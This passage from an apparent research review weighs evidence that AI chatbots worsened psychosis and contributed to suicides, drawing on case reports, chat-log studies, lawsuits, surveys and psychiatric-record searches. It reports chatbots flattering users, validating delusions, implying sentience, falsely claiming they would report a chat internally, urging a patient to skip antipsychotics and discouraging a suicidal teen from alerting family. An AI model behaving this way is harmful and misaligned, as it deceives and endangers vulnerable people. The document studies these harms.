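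Lost sleep may be the most credible way the AI could have contributed to the girl's illness. She recalled that she "would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it". What they discussed may have shaped the form of her illness, since she asked about ancestral practices and later heard ancestors speaking.

The other teenager developed psychosis before he began using a chatbot heavily. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety who thought that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed first-episode psychosis and prescribed daily tablets of the antipsychotic paliperidone. Six weeks later he had barely improved. His parents had noticed him becoming more secretive, and he was now spending most evenings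 alone with a chatbot.

He told a peer-support worker he had come to trust about "Noah", his name for the chatbot, which he called "the only person that understands me". When he voiced doubts about his tablets, Noah's replies supported his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. With his agreement, the team replaced the tablets with monthly injections. They told him they were worried that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but did not argue with him about whether it was right. As part of a plan they drew up together, he deleted the chat history, switched off the chatbot's memory, used it only for short supervised tasks and joined an in-person support group. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

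The patient was already being treated for psychosis when his chatbot use escalated, so the chatbot cannot have caused it. But of the four reports, this one gives the most plausible account of how a chatbot's words could make an illness worse. A chatbot that persuades a patient to skip antipsychotic tablets can do harm without introducing any new delusions. His recovery on injections does not prove that this happened, because injections would have solved the problem of missed doses whatever the cause. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas note that his limited awareness of being ill could also have kept him from taking the tablets. Their report does not reproduce the conversations, so it is unclear how hard the chatbot pushed him to skip his tablets or how far he led it to do so.

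### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's statements until the user is nearly certain of a false belief. The best-recorded example outside a clinic is the case of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed it from his transcript in *The New York Times* in August 2025.

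In May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT for a simple explanation of pi, after his young son showed him a video about it. The first answers were straightforward, but when Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take too flat a view of the world, ChatGPT began praising his insight. Over the following days the conversation produced a supposed new field called "chronoarithmics". ChatGPT soon claimed that the theory could break the encryption protecting much of the internet, and said Brooks should warn the authorities. He wrote to security experts and government agencies. In three weeks he spent about 300 hours on the conversation, while eating and sleeping less. He asked more than 50 times for some kind of reality check, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him.

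Almost nobody answered Brooks's warnings. He then described the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. When he confronted ChatGPT with this, it eventually agreed that the discovery was an illusion and said it would report the conversation within OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later analysed the transcript, found that ChatGPT had no way to do this.

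When the two reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both replied much as ChatGPT had. Gemini may therefore have helped Brooks mainly because he was starting a new conversation, without the earlier enthusiasm in it, rather than because it was a safer product. The British man with mania found after his recovery that a different model answered one of his old prompts by recommending a doctor, but this too may be because the model was starting afresh.

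It is uncertain whether Brooks was ever psychotic. He had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the newspaper saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had used cannabis for years without trouble, and the therapist he saw afterwards did not think he was psychotic. He repeatedly asked for a check and quickly dropped the theory once he got an honest one, which fits a mistake better than a clinical delusion.

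The case that the chatbot caused his belief is nonetheless stronger than the causal case in any of the four clinical reports. He began with a question about pi and had no history of such ideas. The claims of world-changing importance built up in the chatbot's replies, and it is hard to see why else he would have been warning governments about encryption within three weeks. Chatbots can apparently lead a person with no known mental illness into a consuming false belief. That is a serious harm, but it does not show that they can make such a person psychotic.

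Brooks has since sued OpenAI. He also became active in the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report emotional harm from chatbots. The group supplied much of the material for two of the larger collections of cases.

### From press stories to 185 accounts

In 2025, Morrin's team began assembling the earliest collection of cases, drawn from press reports, which became a review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of the same work, concludes that the evidence suggests chatbots reinforce delusions, but not that they cause schizophrenia in people who would not otherwise have developed it.

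That conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because three of the four clinical patients had manic symptoms, and mania or a brief psychosis can be new without being schizophrenia. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) collected a larger set of 35 cases, but they chose them for a link in time between chatbot use and symptoms, and such a link is the weakest evidence for a cause.

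Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed responses to a form on the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and recorded which features it mentioned.

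The researchers judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the 185 accounts. Grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, appeared in 58 of these and persecutory beliefs in 35. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. About half of the 102 accounts described the chatbot as validating the person's beliefs. The consequences were often severe. Of the 185 people, 39 entered hospital, 31 lost a job and 61 had a relationship break down. Four of the accounts written about someone else reported a death by suicide.

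Relatives described isolation in 84 per cent of their accounts and loss of insight in 60 per cent, compared with 31 and 22 per cent in users' own accounts. Morrin and colleagues point out that someone who has lost insight may not know it, and that relatives may be more likely to report the worst cases. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers could not check them because they had no medical records and could not contact anyone.

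The number of suspected first mental illnesses is the study's most important figure for the question of cause, but also one of its least reliable. The raters suspected a first illness in 83 of the 185 people, or 45 per cent, which would suggest that chatbots often act as catalysts. But 53 of the 83 cases came from relatives' accounts, and the relatives' form had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among the users who wrote for themselves, 55 per cent reported a previous psychiatric diagnosis. The raters also agreed less about first illnesses than about almost anything else they recorded, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

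The timing is suggestive but ambiguous. In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, and ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations. But chatbot use was growing throughout the period. The form also opened in August 2025, just after the first wave of news stories, when people with recent troubles were probably the most likely to come forward.

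### Inside the chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people. The logs came from users who reported psychological harm, or from their families. The news site Futurism covered the study in March 2026 under the headline *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), but the number of people studied was small. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, and some participants had already appeared in prominent news stories. The various collections of cases may therefore include several of the same people, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

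The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 28 behaviours, some by users and some by chatbots. They then used an AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to check every message for each behaviour. They tested the model by having human raters judge 560 messages without seeing its answers. The table gives the average rate per participant for some of the chatbot behaviours, and the result of this test.

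| What the chatbot's message did | Share of chatbot messages | Flagged messages that most human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Used mystical themes, such as awakening | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusional belief | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
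| Implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The samples in the last column are tiny, but they show that some rates are more reliable than others. The model was good at spotting claims of sentience and romantic interest, but it seems to have flagged grand significance and false claims about abilities far too readily. In 280 messages randomly chosen for the check, the model found the behaviour in question in 49, while most human raters found it in 25.

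Moore and colleagues' figure for sycophancy also needs careful interpretation. They give it as more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages in their results but more than 80 per cent in their introduction. Their category includes summarising what the user has said, which a good therapist also does.

Some patterns are still hard to dismiss. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot repeatedly implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to turn the conversation romantic.

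Two of the researchers checked by hand every message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17 per cent in the text and 33.3 per cent in a chart. These percentages describe very few people, since only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent five or more violent ones. Human raters checked only a sample of the chatbot's replies, and confirmed just three of the ten that the model had flagged as facilitating self-harm.

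In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a follow-up study of the same logs, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined how users and chatbots influenced each other. They found delusional content in 15.3 per cent of users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots'. They then compared a statistical model in which only the user's delusional statements could influence the chatbot's with one in which influence could run both ways. The two-way model fitted the logs far better, by a margin much too large to put down to chance.

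This is the most direct evidence so far that the chatbots in these conversations did more than echo their users. If they had only echoed them, their earlier messages would not have helped predict what the user wrote next. But the study was not an experiment, so something that the messages don't fully capture, such as a new topic or a sleepless night, could have led to more delusional statements from both sides. The result also concerns only statements within a chat, and the researchers had no diagnoses to compare them with.

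Neither analysis included people who had stayed well. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so delusions were present in all 19 because the selection required them. Where the model was known, about four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, which flattered many of its users, so people who stayed well may have received just as much praise. Moore summarized the findings to Dupré by saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

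## What do the suicide and self-harm cases show?

Most of the public evidence about suicides that followed chatbot use comes from lawsuits. The family's lawyers and the company each quote the messages that help their own case. The public rarely sees a whole transcript, and no jury has yet compared the two versions.

The families accuse chatbots of four failures: not directing a suicidal user to help, supplying information the user could act on, discouraging the user from telling anyone, and encouraging the act itself. These can occur separately, and some are more likely than others to affect the outcome. Omitting a crisis-line number matters only if the user would have called it, while talking a user out of telling their parents may prevent the only intervention that would have stopped them.

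### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, an app on which users chat with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that he started using the app shortly after turning 14 and that his mental health soon declined severely, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also alleged that the program falsely presented itself as a real person and a lover.

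Some of the chatbot messages quoted in her complaint and in *The New York Times* discourage suicide, while others seem to encourage it. When Setzer told his favourite character that he was thinking of suicide, it once replied that he shouldn't talk like that and that it would not let him hurt himself. On another occasion, according to the complaint, he voiced doubts about a plan, and it replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. In their last exchange he wrote of coming "home" to the character, and it urged him to do so. Garcia understood this as encouragement to die. But neither message mentioned death, and a chatbot continuing a love story might have given the same reply whatever he meant. The reply about his plan is better evidence of encouragement. The newspaper also reported that, when he died, the app did not yet show suicidal users a crisis-line message.

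In court, the defendants' main arguments were about law, not about what caused the death. They argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all the claims and that the app was not a product, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of the court records. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would justify a trial.

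The case never went to trial. The parties agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, and Garcia and Setzer's father permanently dropped the case on 15 October. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI had entered bankruptcy proceedings and put itself up for sale three days earlier. The settlement terms are not in the court record, and a settlement is not evidence either way about what caused the death.

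In a related Texas suit, parents alleged that a character had introduced their teenage son to the idea of self-harm by describing how it hurt itself. According to Moen, that case also ended in October 2026, with no ruling on whether the allegations were true.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' suit that August was the first wrongful-death case against OpenAI, according to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026).

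According to the parents' *First Amended Complaint*, when Adam wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him, ChatGPT replied that many anxious people "find solace in imagining an 'escape hatch'". That sentence is defensible on its own, since a therapist might say something similar before asking how much danger the patient was in. A later exchange is much harder to defend. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and suggested that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. His parents also allege that ChatGPT gave him practical information and offered to draft a suicide note.

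OpenAI denies responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the company's answer to the court. OpenAI stated that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. The company said a full reading of the chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It also argued that he had misused the product by bypassing its safeguards. His parents reply that ChatGPT itself had suggested how to do this. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats.

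That objection is fair, but it applies to OpenAI's figure too. A hundred referrals show that ChatGPT did direct him to help, but they don't make up for a reply that discouraged him from alerting his family, and both can occur in one conversation. If OpenAI's account of his history is right, the chatbot did not trigger his suicidal thoughts. It could still have deepened them, or led to a death that his family might have prevented.

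According to Fortune (2025), the parents also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. They point out that the company already blocked users who sought copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the day they sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The case is pending in San Francisco.

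### Zane Shamblin and Mathias Habib

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, killed himself in July 2025 after a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted most of the night. His parents sued OpenAI that November. According to their complaint, he mentioned during the conversation that he would miss his brother's graduation, and ChatGPT dismissed this as a matter of timing. At around four in the morning, he wrote that it was time to end his life, and the chatbot replied with a farewell that included "you did good" (quoted in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). CNN, which reviewed nearly 70 pages of the chats, reported that the chatbot gave him a crisis-line number only after about four and a half hours.

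The published messages show encouragement more clearly in this case than in the other three deaths described here. The chatbot's replies also come closest to the conduct for which a Massachusetts court convicted Michelle Carter, because the chatbot was answering someone in crisis who had just named a reason to live. The messages don't show how likely he would have been to survive the night if the replies had been different. OpenAI wrote in late November 2025 that it was reviewing the new lawsuits against it.

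The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued on 14 October 2026, making a stronger causal claim with less public evidence. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group whose lawyers represent the family, Mathias was healthy and had no history of mental illness. His family alleges that ChatGPT turned their conversations to philosophy unprompted and, over three months, persuaded him that living meant suffering and that dying would set him free. Their lawyers also say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

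If this account is accurate, the chatbot was a catalyst in the strict sense, but the published evidence cannot establish that. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, but a word count does not show who led the conversation. Adolescents often hide depression from their families, and a despairing boy might well seek out philosophy about suffering. The allegation that ChatGPT raised these ideas "unprompted" is the most useful one to check, because the full log would settle it.

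Other families describe much longer exposure. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, who had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died. The mother alleges that the chatbot encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts and failed to intervene over 18 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).

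The table shows how strong the public evidence is for each failure. "Strong" means that quoted messages or undisputed facts show that the failure occurred, whether or not it contributed to the death.

| | Not directing to help | Supplying information | Discouraging disclosure | Encouraging the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer | Strong: no crisis-line message in the app | Not a central claim | Weak | Moderate: one explicit reply, one ambiguous |
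| Raine | Weak: OpenAI counts over 100 referrals | Moderate: the parents quote examples, and OpenAI blames misuse | Strong: a reply against alerting his family | Moderate: an alleged offer to draft a note |
| Shamblin | Moderate: a referral came, but late | Not a central claim | Moderate: a reply excusing him from contacting his mother | Strong: a farewell that approved of the act |
| Habib | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Alleged, through ideas about death and not direct urging |

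### How a court decides what caused a death

To win a civil case, a family has to prove that its account is more likely than not to be true. In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, jurors given the standard instruction decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct generally fails the test if the same harm would have occurred without it. Jurors therefore consider what would have happened otherwise, much as a scientist would, but they consider only one person and can accept an answer that is only probably right.

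The answer for the whole population can differ from the answer for a single case. Suppose a perfect study found that using chatbots raised the risk of suicide by 30 per cent. Of every 130 suicides among users, 100 would have happened anyway and 30 would be due to chatbots. That would be a public-health disaster, yet on the statistics alone, the chance that a particular death was one of the 30 would be only 23 per cent, well short of "more likely than not". To win a lawsuit, a family would need evidence particular to the case, such as the messages from the last night. Conversely, even if chatbots prevented more suicides than they caused, a company could still be liable for a death that a defective chatbot caused.

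Courts and scientists may also use different comparisons. Researchers often compare people who use chatbots with people who don't, while courts hearing a defective product claim usually compare the product with a safer version of itself. In the Setzer case, Judge Conway wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", as Law360 reported. A jury would have had to consider whether Setzer would have lived if the app had checked his age or handled his messages about suicide differently, which is a separate question from whether he would have lived if chatbots didn't exist.

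Defendants can also argue that suicide is the person's own act. American courts have traditionally treated a deliberate suicide as a new cause, so that someone who committed an earlier wrong is not liable for the death. They make exceptions, for example where a hospital or jail had a duty to protect the person, or where the wrong left the person unable to control the impulse. A 1960 California appeal decision, *Tate v. Canonica*, also allows a claim where the defendant meant to cause serious distress and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Families respond that the deaths were foreseeable, which is why the Raines stress what OpenAI's systems had detected.

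The defence that a user's suicide was their own act does not settle the scientific question of whether the chatbot contributed to it. People who die by suicide after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide also act for themselves, but the coverage still raises the number of deaths.

The litigation over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, shows how the legal question differs from the scientific one. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. Both involve the same conversations, but the defence that a suicide is the person's own act does not apply to his mother's death. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case until the state case ended (Daily Journal, 2026).

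### Where the litigation stands

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026, according to Moen, and the families suing OpenAI were still awaiting an answer when KQED reported on them on 1 December. The closest verdicts are against prominent social media platforms, which state courts in New Mexico and California found liable for harm to minors in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts suggest that a jury may accept that the design of an online product can injure a child, but they are little evidence of whether a chatbot's words can cause a suicide.

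The Raine case is one of a growing group of cases before a single judge in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California (2026) heard the request to combine the cases in January 2026, and the first order covered twelve, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the group had grown to about two dozen by July, and that lawyers expected it to reach 50 or more and the litigation to take years. By 1 December the group numbered 33, including the Habib case, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some plaintiffs allege psychosis, not suicide. The increase is a poor guide to how often such deaths occur because it reflects publicity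 and the work of a few law firms as well as any harm.

States have also begun to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is deception. The states allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they caused harms such as suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. They also allege that the models make users dependent through sycophancy and imitation of human emotion.

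A state can usually win a deceptive-marketing case by showing that a company's claims misled consumers, without proving that the product killed a particular person. A verdict for the states would therefore be weaker evidence of causation than a verdict for the Raines, even if it cost OpenAI more.

### What users report

People whom a chatbot has helped through a crisis have no reason to sue. Surveys can reach them, although surveys miss everyone who died.

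*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support in the past year and had recent mental-health problems. Just over half had experienced suicidal ideation in that year, and 37.1 per cent had actively thought about killing themselves. Most (71.3 per cent) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62.4 per cent, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40.1 per cent said they had nobody they trusted to talk to.

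About three-quarters of them found the conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3.0 per cent found them harmful or destabilising that often. Yet 54.0 per cent reported that a chatbot had done at least one of three things the researchers classed as "harm-facilitating": encouraging or normalising a harmful behaviour, discouraging the user from talking to other people, or reinforcing an ungrounded belief. One of these was enough to count, and the harmful behaviour or belief need not have concerned suicide, so the figure does not mean that chatbots encouraged half of these people to harm themselves.

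People at higher risk reported more of it. The share was 44.1 per cent among participants without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7 per cent among those with them, and 90.5 per cent among the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. Participants with suicidal ideation reported similar benefits to those without it, but they relied more on the chatbot and described more harmful experiences.

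This pattern does not show that the chatbots made anyone suicidal. People in a worse state may write messages that draw worse replies, or may remember bad replies better. Exposure to harm-facilitating behaviour was unrelated to how often people used AI, which is evidence against a simple effect of time spent. What the chatbot writes could still have an effect.

The researchers then compared particular chatbot behaviours with how people felt and acted afterwards, adjusting for distress, active suicidal thoughts, self-harm, hospital stays and frequency of use. Sycophancy had the strongest link with bad outcomes, with a correlation of 0.39 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Helping users organise their thoughts was associated with better outcomes and fewer bad ones. The adjustment removes some alternative explanations, but everyone answered only once and from memory,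 so the outcome may have affected how people described what the chatbot did.

The survey also contains evidence that chatbots help some people stay safe. Staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was a very important goal for 107 participants, and 61 per cent of them said AI helped often or almost every time. Among the 98 participants who answered a question about whether they had delayed acting on such urges, those whose chatbot had helped them organise their thoughts were more likely to have delayed.

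Some users credit a chatbot with saving their lives. In a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, Maples and colleagues (2024) reported that 30 said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Like the bereaved families who blame a chatbot, these students can't know what would have happened without it, and suicidal crises often pass. But someone who was awake at night, told nobody else and felt calmer after a conversation has a plausible reason to think it mattered. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so chatbots could be helping many people in crisis and harming many others, and anecdotes can't show which happens more often.

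### When a user refuses help

Lawsuits and new laws often focus on whether a chatbot refers a suicidal user to a crisis line or another source of help. California has required companion chatbots to do this since January 2026. The survey gives reason to doubt that such referrals are enough. Of its 202 participants, 89.1 per cent had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support, but receiving such suggestions more often was not clearly linked to contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer looked more useful, and were associated with about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person.

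*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond when a user turns down a referral to outside help. In September 2026 the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. A simulated user disclosed a wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts or an intention to act. The user declined each referral, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and then changed the subject to medieval history. One AI model judged whether each reply still recommended outside help, and another coded the replies in more detail. A human rater checked a sample of 100.

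Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7 per cent it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they persisted after that. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. On average, chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when the user disclosed an intention to act than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. But after the change of subject, the odds that the chatbot would raise outside help again were about ten times as high for users who had disclosed an intention to act.

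Persistence alone is not a good measure of safety. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely mentioned outside help again. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals almost without limit, but asked about safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies after the subject changed. Nobody has established which approach prevents more deaths.

Two other findings are more troubling. Chatbots that stopped referring users sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is close to what the Raines allege ChatGPT did with Adam. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one was less persistent in referring users. Persistence fell most in OpenAI's two lines, by about half. A company can therefore improve a chatbot's first reply to a suicidal user while the rest of the conversation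 stays the same or gets worse.

The user in the test was a script with no age or history, and it gave the same refusals whatever the chatbot had written, whereas a real person might explain or relent. The researchers reached the models through a programming interface, without the extra instructions and safety systems that companies may add to their apps. Because no real person took part, the results show how the chatbots behaved but not how that behaviour would affect someone.

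It is also unclear whether talking to a chatbot leads suicidal people towards human help or away from it. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which people's intentions to seek help from chatbots for suicidal thoughts were largely unrelated to their intentions to seek it from other people. This supports neither possibility. But intentions are a weak guide to what people do in a crisis, and what the chatbot writes may affect whether they seek human help. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people whose chatbot behaved like a human therapist or urged them to keep talking were more likely to use AI in place of human support.

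Crisis counsellors usually try to find out why a person is refusing help. In the scripted conversations, the chatbots almost never did. They urged users to seek help after a refusal in 8,818 replies, and asked what was stopping them in 173 of those.

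## How common is it, and is it more than coincidence?

Individual cases cannot show how often chatbots harm people, because they leave out the users who stayed well. Several researchers and two AI companies have tried to estimate the frequency by starting from a known number of patients, acquaintances, users or conversations.

### Two searches of psychiatric records

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to discard accidental matches, which left 73 patients. They judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions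 involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

The 28 patients with chatbot-worsened psychosis make up 0.013 per cent of all patients in the study, or about 1 in 7,700. But the study includes people treated for depression, anxiety and other conditions, so the rate among patients with psychosis must be higher. If one patient in 20 had a psychotic disorder, for example, the rate among them would be about 1 in 385. The study also cannot test whether chatbots worsen psychosis, because the researchers counted only cases in which they thought a chatbot had worsened it.

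Of these 28 patients, 17 (61 per cent) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 per cent of patients who had delusions about AI without using it and 18 per cent of those whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. But the way doctors take notes could produce the same pattern. A doctor meeting a patient for the first time is likely to ask what has changed recently, whereas someone with long-standing schizophrenia may see the same doctor for years without either of them mentioning a chatbot. Age may also contribute, because young adults are more likely both to use chatbots and to have a first episode. The patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen had a median age of 27.5, compared with 36.5 for those who had delusions about AI without using it.

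A first psychotic episode does not mean that the chatbot started the illness. Of the 28 cases, the researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 (64 per cent), as the object of the delusion in 6 (21 per cent) and as a catalyst in 3 (11 per cent). One case fitted no category. They reserved "catalyst" for people who had previously been healthy, and few of these patients had been. Twenty-five had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had stayed in a psychiatric hospital before. Only 11 had been psychotic before, so at least 5 of the first-episode patients must have been in hospital earlier for another psychiatric problem. Even the three catalyst cases are uncertain, because the researchers had doctors' notes and not chat logs, and the notes may omit early symptoms that nobody noticed.

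Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. Growth in chatbot use could explain this even if GPT-4o was no more harmful than earlier models. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and more than 800 million two years later. If it averaged 100 million in the 17 months of the study before the release and 500 million in the 23 months after it, about 87 per cent of all use would have come after the release. If cases rose only in proportion to use, about 24 of the 28 would have come after it too. Doctors also named ChatGPT in the records of only 15 cases, so some of these patients may never have used GPT-4o.

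The Danish study by Østergaard's group looked for a wider range of harms. The researchers searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT suggested. They found 126 patients whose notes contained one of these words, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 5 with eating disorders. The notes of 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as learning about symptoms or easing loneliness.

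Petrova (2026) points out in *AI and mental health* that staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. This is probably the study's most important weakness. Only 0.23 per cent of the patients had a chatbot mentioned in their notes, but half of the patients were 27 or younger, and many more must have used one. The 38 patients are 0.07 per cent of everyone in the records, which is probably far too low an estimate of the rate of harm. They are also 30 per cent of the patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, which is probably far too high, because doctors have more reason to record chatbot use that seems to be causing trouble. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two. Østergaard's group warned against reading the results as a rate.

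### Estimates from outside hospitals

Many people who develop strange beliefs while using a chatbot never see a psychiatrist. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to include them by surveying his readers about people they knew. He did not tell readers the subject beforehand, so that those who knew of a case would not be more likely to take part. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases of AI psychosis among themselves, their families, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 such people, which gives 623,400 people and a rate of about 1 in 8,000. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year, since chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

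Alexander then read the case descriptions, 60 of which seemed relevant and were clear enough to classify. In 19 of them the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 there was some other risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. In 16 the person had no known risk factor but had only become eccentric. The other 6 had apparently gone from no known risk factor to full psychosis. He therefore put the rate of AI psychosis in this strict sense at a tenth of the looser figure, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

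To test the method, Alexander also asked how many of the same people had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates. This suggests that his guess of 150 people was reasonable. But it is much easier to know a friend's name than whether he has had hallucinations, and a friend with no known risk factor may have one that he keeps private. The strict estimate also depends on only six people, and no doctor examined them for the survey. Alexander's figures are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates, which is how he offered them.

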